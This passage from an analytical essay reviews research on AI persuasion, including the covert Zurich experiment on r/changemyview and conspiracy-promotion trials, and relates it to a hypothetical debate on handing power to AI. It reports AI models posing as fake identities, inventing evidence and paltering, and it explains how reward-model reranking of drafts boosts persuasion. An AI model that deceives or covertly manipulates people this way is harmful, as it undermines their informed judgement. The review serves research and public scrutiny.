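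These results don't isolate the effect of tailoring. The 81.2% figure compares an AI that had personal data with humans who had none, so it could reflect the data, the difference between AI and humans, or both. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates tailoring, and the paper originally reported a statistically significant advantage for GPT-4 with the data (P = 0.04), but this was a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, reports that tailoring raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% and a P value of 0.07. Salvi and colleagues now advise caution in crediting GPT-4's advantage to tailoring alone.

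Moving from 0.04 to 0.07 changes the evidence only slightly. The original result was already weak, and an interval from slightly harmful to more than double the odds mostly shows that the experiment was too small to answer the question. But by then the larger number had circulated widely as a measure of tailoring's effect. *AI's new power of persuasion*, a press article from EPFL, the university where most of the team worked, quotes the co-author Robert West calling the result "Cambridge Analytica on steroids", after the consultancy notorious for targeting voters with Facebook data.

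How GPT-4 used the data is also unclear. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between its tailored and untailored texts, and they suspect that GPT-4 raised different points when it tailored them. Human debaters gained nothing from the same six facts, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to read and use them.

### The covert accounts on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post AI-written replies there without telling anyone.

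According to the team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the tailored condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third, a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on delta-winning comments imitated the forum's style. In all three conditions, the system wrote 16 drafts, an AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

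Tailored replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time, generic replies 16.8%, and replies in the forum's style 9.0%. The team calculated a rate of 2.7% for human commenters. It ranked the tailored replies in the 99th percentile among the forum's regular users, and in the 98th percentile among users who had already won many deltas.

Many of the replies relied on invented identities. The moderators' announcement, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later coded 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed some identity in the first person. They also found that 46.1% "targeted" an identity, but this is weaker evidence of tailoring than the word suggests, because they counted mentions of groups such as "teenagers" whether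 or not the reader belonged to them. The team that ran the experiment said it had manually reviewed every comment for harm, so someone presumably read these claims and let them through. Lynn Sanders wanted deliberation to make room for testimony, but here a machine produced fake testimony that the forum's users took for real.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and told users on 26 April. They said they would have refused permission, and complained that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments that the ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting the commission again. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had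 seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job without that trust.

The researchers replied that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. At first the university also opposed stopping publication. It formally warned the principal investigator, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Then Reddit's chief lawyer announced "formal legal demands". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said that the researchers had themselves decided not to publish. It also said that its ethics committee had given them non-binding advice beforehand to justify the approach better, inform participants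 as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The instructions for the profiling model contained the false statement that the users had given informed consent.

### What the Reddit numbers can support

The study has no final paper, and the comparison between AI and human commenters is the weakest part of the summary. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to humans or AI. The human figure of 2.7% is an average over everyone who commented, including people who quickly wrote a single line, while each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. The team had commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it dropped those that had since been deleted. In *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program*, Alpert and Adams (2025) object that the researchers did not control for bots, trolls or the way the delta system works, and that some of the "people" they persuaded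 may have been language models. A delta is a public courtesy as well as a report of a changed mind.

The comparison also favored the humans in one respect, because their baseline counted a delta awarded anywhere in the discussion below a comment. The results held after the team adjusted for how quickly replies appeared, and it is hard to attribute all of a sixfold difference to flaws in the comparison. Still, the invented identities make it impossible to say how much of the difference came from better arguments and how much from lying about who was speaking.

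Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the lying makes the Reddit study more informative, since anyone using AI to persuade illegitimately would lie too. He contrasts the study's result with an OpenAI test in which contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. His point about realism seems right, but the gap between the two percentiles doesn't measure the benefit of deception, because the Reddit figure is based on deltas per comment and the OpenAI figure on ratings of a text.

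The study is better evidence about tailoring than its reputation suggests, because the team randomly assigned posts to the generic and tailored conditions, which used the same models and the same tournament. The difference between them was 1.2 percentage points. Assuming an even split, each condition had about 160 posts, which gives a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. That rules out a very large benefit from guessing a poster's age and politics, but not a moderate one. The archive that Reddit allowed the moderators to release doesn't record which condition each comment came from, so nobody outside the team can check whether the tailored replies invented more identities.

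### Seventy-seven thousand people

The largest of the three studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), was designed to separate such effects. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They compared how persuasive different versions of AI were, with no human persuaders.

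| What changed | Comparison | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model scale | Ten times the computation in training | 1.59 |
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Reward model on open models | With and without | 2.32 |
| Reward model on frontier models | With and without | 0.63 |
| Imitating successful conversations | With and without | 0.26 (chance could explain it) |
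| Prompting | Told to give facts and evidence, against told only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Tailoring | With and without personal information | 0.43 |

The tailoring figure averages three methods. The simplest gave the model the person's starting opinion and their written explanation of it. The other two also used nine demographic and political facts, either to train the persuader or to train a second model that chose its replies. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The confidence interval for the average, from 0.22 to 0.64 points, excludes zero, so tailoring did help, by about 5% of the untailored effect of 8.5 points.

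All three studies are consistent with a modest benefit from tailoring when tailored AI is compared with untailored AI. Salvi and colleagues got a large but very uncertain estimate, the Reddit team got a small and uncertain one, and Hackenburg and colleagues got a small one with a narrow interval. The dramatic figures (81.2%, and 18.0% against 2.7%) came from comparing tailored AI with humans, and the AI may have had most of that advantage even without personal data.

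An earlier experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts's *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, also found that messages GPT-4 tailored to a reader's personal attributes were no more persuasive than its generic ones, even when it had more attributes to work with. The best case for a policy may be the same for most people, or GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular demographic groups believe and so tailored its messages badly. When two psychologists cautioned against reading too much into this result, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that better models or methods might make tailoring more effective, and described their result as more like a lower bound.

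*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that researchers should ask which form of tailoring works best and by how much, rather than whether tailoring helps. It reasons that a persuader with personal data has strictly more options than one without, so some form of tailoring must be at least as good as none. That reasoning holds for an ideal persuader, who would ignore the data whenever it didn't help. A real model that knows a reader's age may resort to a stereotype and become less persuasive.

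These experiments also measure tailoring rather narrowly, since a model in any conversation can tailor its replies to what the listener has just said. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were about 3 to 3.6 points more persuasive than 200-word messages from the same models. Some of that gain must come from the greater length, but some may come from answering the listener's objections. The 0.43 points are the further gain from personal information.

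### Choosing among twelve replies

The reward model built by Hackenburg and colleagues is the clearest case of a model trained to persuade. They took 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to change someone's opinion, and trained a second copy of GPT-4o to predict from the conversation so far how much the person's belief would change. At each turn, the persuading model drafts at least twelve replies, the reward model scores them, and the person sees only the highest-scoring one.

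A simple calculation shows when this should work. Suppose that the true effects of the drafts vary around their average with standard deviation *s*, and that the reward model's scores have correlation *r* with those effects. The highest of twelve random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain per reply is about

gain ≈ 1.63 × *r* × *s*

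The gain is zero if the scores are worthless, because *r* is then zero. It is also small if all twelve drafts are much alike, because *s* is then small and even a perfect judge has little to choose from. This may be why the method helped frontier models less, since the researchers suspect that these models produce more consistent replies. Doubling the number of drafts to twenty-four raises the 1.63 only to about 1.95.

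The method made Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The largest companies therefore need not have the advantage in persuasion. A small group for or against succession could in principle do the same, but it would need some tens of thousands of conversations with recorded changes of opinion. It is also unknown whether a reward model trained on British policy would pick good replies about succession.

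Training a model to imitate past successes has worked less consistently. Hackenburg's team trained models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations and got no clear gain. On Reddit, the version trained on delta-winning comments did about half as well as the generic one. But in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found that such training helped. They started with a small Llama model trained on conspiracy websites, which got it to write persuasive texts at all, and then trained it further on persuasive arguments. Among 835 participants who read texts on ten political questions, the extra training raised the average change in attitude from 0.103 to 0.178, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. A third stage, which trained the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added almost nothing.

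The models' different starting points probably explain much of this. A model that has mainly learned to write like a conspiracy website can improve a lot by training on decent arguments, whereas the models in the *Science* study could already converse persuasively. The failure of the third stage is also weak evidence against reward models, because Dalmiere and colleagues built the pairs from the same arguments they had used in the second stage.

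Their study bears only indirectly on tailoring. Every AI-written text used the reader's profile, so the experiment can't show what tailoring contributed. GPT-4's tailored texts shifted opinions no more than a neutral text did, but this null result is not very firm. When the researchers let the effect depend on people's starting opinions, GPT-4's texts shifted opinions more than the neutral text at all three levels of starting opinion they checked. They had not preregistered the study, and they had based its sample size on Salvi's 81.2%, which they read as the benefit of tailoring.

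### More persuasive and less accurate

The methods that made AI more persuasive in the *Science* study also tended to make it less accurate. The researchers rated 466,769 claims using an AI system with web search, whose ratings they checked against those of professional fact-checkers, and found that 81% were accurate. But when they prompted the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop. Using the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the older one and 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

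The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of false claims rose slightly, but it didn't become more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims gave no extra benefit after accounting for the total number of claims. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones and starts making false claims. If so, the loss of accuracy could shrink as models come to know more or check their claims better. In the later contest with champion debaters, some models were more accurate than the humans.

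Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, training and tailoring would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who began by disagreeing. Such an AI would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

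The two versions of GPT-4o raise a different problem for a long deliberation. They had the same name and were about the same size, but OpenAI's routine post-training had changed how persuasive and how truthful they were. If an assembly consulted a commercial model for a year, its adviser could be more persuasive and less accurate in March than it had been the previous August, even if nobody had decided to influence the assembly. This is an inference from one pair of versions.

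### Different reasons for the same hand-off

Suppose an AI is arguing for a hand-off and knows something about each member of the assembly. It tells a religious member that humanity holds the world in trust and may pass that trust to wiser stewards. It tells a utilitarian that AI minds could enjoy far more well-being than human ones, and a grandmother that an AI government would keep her grandchildren safe. All three members then vote for the hand-off.

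The three arguments don't fit together. If the utilitarian's argument is right, the successors might do better to spend resources on AI minds than on the grandchildren, and the grandmother would surely want to know that. The utilitarian might have asked what evidence there is that the stewards are conscious. But each of them heard only the argument they were least likely to attack. No one had to defend the same case for the hand-off against questions from every member, so the vote could fail the standard of responsiveness to reasons even if each member had thought carefully about what they heard.

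People often agree on a policy for different reasons, and there is nothing wrong with that. John Rawls called this an "overlapping consensus" and thought that a stable liberal society depended on it. But in an open debate the grandmother can hear what the utilitarian has accepted and object to it, whereas she may never learn of it if an AI tailors its arguments to each person in private.

The evidence that tailoring would also win many more votes is weak. In the *Science* study, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points of persuasive effect, so tailoring added about as much as one and a half extra claims. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts raised its count from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25. The study also tested a strategy close to the one imagined here, telling the model to recast the issue in terms of the listener's own moral values.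 This worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. On British policy issues, then, an advocate who could already give each listener many claims would have gained little by adjusting them to the listener's religion or family.

Tailoring might matter more for arguments about succession. It helps only if different people respond to different arguments, and the *Science* results suggest that on ordinary policy they mostly respond to the same ones. Opinions about replacing humanity may depend much more on whether someone believes in souls, counts all well-being equally, or thinks first of their children. The models in these experiments also had very little information about their listeners, whereas an assistant that someone has confided in for years would have a great deal. Both are reasons to expect an effect larger than 0.43 points, but nobody has measured one.

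Tailoring can damage public examination whatever that number is. An advocate who believes that tailoring works may use it even if a single public argument would persuade just as many people, and the assembly would then have a set of private arguments to sort out.

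## Conspiracy theories argued both ways by the same model

People deliberating with an AI's help would be in less danger if AI were more persuasive when it was right. In 2024 there seemed to be good evidence for this. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's own version of the theory with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, so someone who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would end at about 64. The effect was still there two months later.

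The paper needed a correction in 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers and still show the main result, a reduction in belief of about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced this result in two experiments.

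GPT-4 had only argued against the theories, so the experiment couldn't show how well it would have done arguing for them. Many people still took the result as a sign that AI persuasion favours the truth. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, varied the conversations in eight ways to find out why debunking worked, and found that it worked mainly because of facts and evidence.

### The same model on the other side

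In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared the same model arguing for and against conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue that the theory was true or that it was false, and participants then rated their belief again. Because the participants were undecided, similar people heard each side, whereas committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

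| Model | Arguing for the theory (points) | Arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

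These are changes from before to after the conversation. Every group in the experiments had a persuasive conversation, because earlier work had found almost no change in groups that didn't have one.

GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. The difference was 1.5 points in favour of promoting the theory, with a confidence interval from −1.0 to 4.0, so any advantage for the truth was probably no more than a point. For standard GPT-4o, the interval includes an advantage for the truth of up to 3.6 points. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to.

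The models had explicit permission to invent evidence, except in the row where the researchers asked for accuracy. Gemini and Grok invented most of their evidence. Claude made far fewer false claims and raised belief at least as much, so making more of them doesn't seem to have helped.

People also rated the AI more highly when it misled them. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said they had learned more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). They found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 among people who heard the case against. They rated the AI about equally unbiased in both conditions. The misleading AI probably got higher ratings because participants had picked theories they half believed, so the debunking AI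 had to contradict them. An assembly that chose its AI advisers by asking members which ones they found informative and trustworthy could therefore choose worse ones.

Debunking produced more very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Promotion persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to mostly give it up. The average starting belief was 55, which left slightly more room to fall than to rise, but the same pattern appeared in the later experiments. This may be an advantage for the truth, but it doesn't help much in a vote, where slightly swaying an undecided person can count as much as completely changing someone's mind.

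The truth had its clearest advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would publicly post in favour of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points. After promotion by Claude or Grok, it rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance, even though private belief had moved a lot. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe. If that holds for succession, open discussion might filter out some bad arguments that a secret ballot would let through. But this caution presumably comes from a fear of being proved wrong, which is unlikely to happen on a question that nobody can check.

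### Corrections that came straight away

After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had probably misled them. A second AI then corrected the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after a conversation with GPT-4o, then fell to 10 after the correction.

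So the new beliefs could be corrected, at least within the first few minutes. But conditions were nearly ideal, because the correction came immediately and the correcting AI had the full transcript and the persuader's instructions. Outside an experiment, someone would first have to notice that a private conversation had been misleading.

Corrections may also work less well when readers see them together with the misleading text. *Beyond Detection* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI fact-checking system whose explanations were about as persuasive as those of the fact-checking site Snopes when the system was right. When it was wrong, its explanations misled readers and could undermine the human fact-check even when the two appeared side by side.

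### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues changed only the instructions. They removed permission to invent evidence and told standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. They had not preregistered this experiment separately, and they label its results exploratory.

The effect of promotion fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while debunking lost little or nothing. Part of the drop came from the model changing sides. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't do so, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model kept arguing for the theory, and its effect was 64% of the standard model's, or roughly 7.6 points. The two groups together give:

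0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3

That is close to the measured 4.6. The researchers attribute the drop largely to the model's refusals, but on these figures about half of it came from weaker arguments. The 7.6 points are also worrying, because a model that mostly kept to accurate claims, and kept trying to persuade, still moved people noticeably towards theories that were nearly all false.

It could do this by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A persuader can stress the suggestive facts, leave out the context, or put two true claims next to each other so that they seem connected. *JANUS* (2026) tests language models for this kind of distortion and draws on older research showing that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers also affect how people interpret them. A fact-checker who rates each claim separately will miss all of these effects.

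GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had a stricter version of the accuracy rule built in. When the researchers told it to promote a theory and allowed it to make things up, it tried to do so in only 21.4% of conversations. In 62.5% it argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied with the same instructions between 88% and 97% of the time. So a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't argue for conspiracy theories, but most of the leading developers tested had not done so in early 2026.

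An assembly might want that kind of refusal for false factual claims but still be uneasy about it for succession. Refusing to argue for a hand-off, or against one, favors the other side, and the model's developer cannot justify that by citing a fact-check.

### What the listener already knows

People are better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones when they know something about the subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. Before the students had any experience with the AI, they adopted its answer on questions they were already confident about 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions they felt least sure about, they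 were not detectably more likely to adopt a right answer than a wrong one.

This helps explain why the truth did so well in the quiz run by Liu and colleagues. Participants in that quiz got 70% right on their own. The students scored 49%, no better than guessing.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to distrust an adviser that keeps misleading them. In one experiment, the AI argued against the correct answer each student was most confident in. When students had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation, an adviser that had always been right talked 67% of them out of their answer, while one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without that feedback, the always-right adviser persuaded 38% and the always-wrong one 48%, a difference that chance could explain. In a similar experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong adviser as incorrect more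 often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but in the last conversation they followed the two about equally often (89% and 90%).

People seem likely to struggle to spot a misleading adviser on AI succession, because few of them know much about it and nobody has a known correct answer to check the advice against. This is an inference from a result about physics puzzles, but it is hard to see why people would do better on a harder question.

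### What a fact-checker could settle about succession

An accuracy rule would be useful for some claims in a debate over a hand-off, because they would be as easy to check as claims about aircraft trails. One is about whether experts think today's chatbots are conscious. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) reports that most experts see little or no evidence that any are. Another is about whether an AI that already runs part of an electricity grid has caused fewer blackouts than the engineers who ran it before.

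It would do much less for the claim that a particular AI has experiences, because some researchers regard the evidence on AI consciousness as inconclusive and there is no agreed test. It would do nothing for the claim that a future full of happy AI minds would be better than a smaller human one, since people could agree on every fact and still disagree about that. Forecasts fall in between, because someone can eventually check whether AI rule went well, but after an irreversible hand-off the answer would come too late to be useful.

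When Costello and colleagues measured accuracy, their system excluded inferences and value judgements before rating any claims. That makes sense for conspiracy theories, but in an argument about AI succession it would leave out much of what the two sides disagree about.

Even checkable claims leave plenty of room for paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a survey in which most American respondents saw some possibility that language models are conscious. An AI arguing for a hand-off could report that finding accurately and leave out what experts think. An AI arguing against it could report the experts' view accurately and omit that it concerns current systems, when the hand-off would be to future ones.

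Beliefs about AI consciousness could greatly affect the debate. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) warns that people who come to believe AI systems are conscious may be drawn to AI pioneer Richard Sutton's view that humanity should prepare for succession and not fear it.

A shortage of facts might weaken an AI persuader, but probably wouldn't stop it. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested debunking in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Conversations with an AI lowered belief by about 7 points more than conversations on an unrelated topic, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of the known facts. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence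 than in conversations about older theories, and more often urged caution or asked people what would change their minds. In a debate about AI succession, those methods would seem to favor people who want to wait. Nobody tested whether an AI could argue for a conspiracy theory as effectively with so few facts.

### Persuasion about right and wrong

A few experiments from 2026, much smaller than the political ones, test persuasion on moral questions directly. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, and an AI then gave them counterarguments. About 32% reversed their judgment on whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and about 37% reversed theirs on whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop it.

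Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Among people with ratings on both sides of the midpoint, harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and lenient ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and both changes were still there two weeks later. Because the starting rating determined the direction of persuasion, some of the change could be extreme answers drifting back towards the middle, though the researchers say their additional analyses rule that out. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because they rated the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one as equally convincing. This evidence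 is rather indirect, since people can rate a chatbot's convincingness without revealing whether they suspected a motive.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the study with the most direct bearing on policy. The researchers built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules, such as never intentionally killing an innocent person, and one that reasoned from whatever would produce the best overall outcome. In the first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one version or the other. Afterwards, people who had talked with the rule-based model scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-based thinking than the other group, and the other group scored 0.98 higher on outcome-based thinking. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73.

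In the second experiment, 274 Americans either discussed the dilemmas with one of the models or answered them alone. They then judged 11 policies that their local government might adopt, such as compulsory organ donation and gun restrictions, none of which the models had argued for or against. Stronger rule-based thinking after talking with the rule-based model was associated with a lower intention to vote for all 11, including policies that usually appeal to opposite political camps. The outcome-based model had no such effect, perhaps because people who agree that outcomes matter can still disagree about what the outcomes will be. Lyu and colleagues inferred the link from a statistical model in which the conversation affects voting intentions by changing moral thinking, which is weaker evidence than a direct difference in support between the groups would be.

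A hand-off would also be a new policy. If the effect carried over, an assistant that reasoned from rules could make assembly members warier of a hand-off by discussing trolley problems with them, without mentioning AI.

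## Writing assistants and AI-drafted group statements

An AI can also influence people who never ask it for an argument, by suggesting wording for their own arguments. Members of an assembly would have a lot to write, including submissions, amendments and a final recommendation. This influence is harder to recognize than persuasion in an open debate, because a suggested sentence looks like help with typing.

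### Finishing other people's sentences

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) reported the original experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had a GPT-3 writing assistant that suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused, and they could accept its suggestions one word at a time. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society when it helped one group and bad when it helped the other.

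People whose writing assistant was slanted toward one side were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people writing alone. Accepting suggestions to finish sooner doesn't fully explain this. On average, people with the slanted assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% whole from its suggestions. The slant was largest in posts by people who finished quickly, but it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes to write five sentences.

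The assistants also shifted participants' own attitudes. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had made an effect easier to find by strongly biasing the assistant and picking a topic on which few people hold entrenched views. They also surveyed people only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted.

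Few writers noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Of those who disagreed with it, 30% thought so, but more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, including Jakesch, tested about 2,500 people on more contested subjects, such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, people of all political leanings moved towards the assistant's side, and further than people who simply received ready-written arguments. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, an aggregator's summary, puts the shift at roughly half a point on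 a scale from 1 to 5. That would be about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale, close to what AI persuaders achieved against champion debaters, but the topics and comparison groups differ too much to rank the two methods.

The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions, which surprised Williams-Ceci, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. After the conspiracy conversations in the previous section, by contrast, a second AI reversed the effect by correcting false claims one by one. A biased writing assistant may never make a false claim, so a warning about it gives the writer no specific claim to reconsider.

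It isn't clear why the suggestions work. One explanation, which Digital Watch reports, is that people in effect write the biased view themselves. Psychologists have found that stating a position can move a person towards it. But according to Particle.news, attitudes shifted even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. The suggestions may have changed what those people wrote in their own words, or just interrupted them and made them think about the other side's points. Gradual persuasion by good arguments seems less likely, at least in the first experiment, where the posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence.

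If the shift from 35% to 45% carried over to succession, which is an inference, ten more members of an assembly of 100 would favour a hand-off without hearing a speech for it. Their errors wouldn't cancel out, because everyone using the same assistant would move in the same direction.

Researchers made those assistants lean, but people can also measure whether ordinary assistants lean on a given subject. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues, each worded three ways, with 3,916 templates taken from real requests for writing help, giving almost 2.5 million prompts. Its opening example is a popular model that tends to write negatively about AI regulation and so turns opinion against it. An assembly could test assistants on succession in the same way before choosing one.

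### Drafts that people prefer to their own

An assistant with no agenda can still change how readers see its user. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version based on the person's rating of the proposition, their bullet points or their full paragraph. The person could edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

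Writers changed the AI's version only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways. They preferred the AI's version to the paragraph they had just written 63% of the time, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better.

Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were written with AI help found writers clearer and much more informative when they had used it. Those writers also seemed 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme on 100-point scales, as well as better educated and richer. Most writers had said that they didn't want to seem more extreme, but warning them that AI tends to have this effect did not reliably change how often they edited the draft or preferred it.

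With the AI's help, people whose own paragraphs made them seem unusually unconfident gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained 2.6. Such help could get a hearing for someone who would otherwise struggle to put a case to an assembly, which is much of what the standard of equal capability requires. Lynn Sanders might have had reservations, because the AI helped people by making them sound more like the privileged speakers who she thought already dominated deliberation.

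Paragraphs written with AI also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than paragraphs the writers wrote alone. This advantage was 2.9 points when the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, but was not detectable when it had barely changed this. So a draft that preserves how its user comes across may be no more persuasive than what the user would have written alone.

Röttger and colleagues found that telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably make its drafts more faithful. Generating several drafts and using trained reward models to pick the most faithful one cut the added extremity by 55%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%. A company that wants people to use its assistant therefore has little reason to adopt this method. The study used paragraphs about British politics, but if assistants also make drafts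 more extreme in a debate about succession, both sides could look more certain and further apart than they are, and members might give up on an available compromise.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

AI can also draft for a whole group. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher behind the standard of responsiveness to reasons. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later paper on the system, sets out the procedure for a group of up to five people:

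1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
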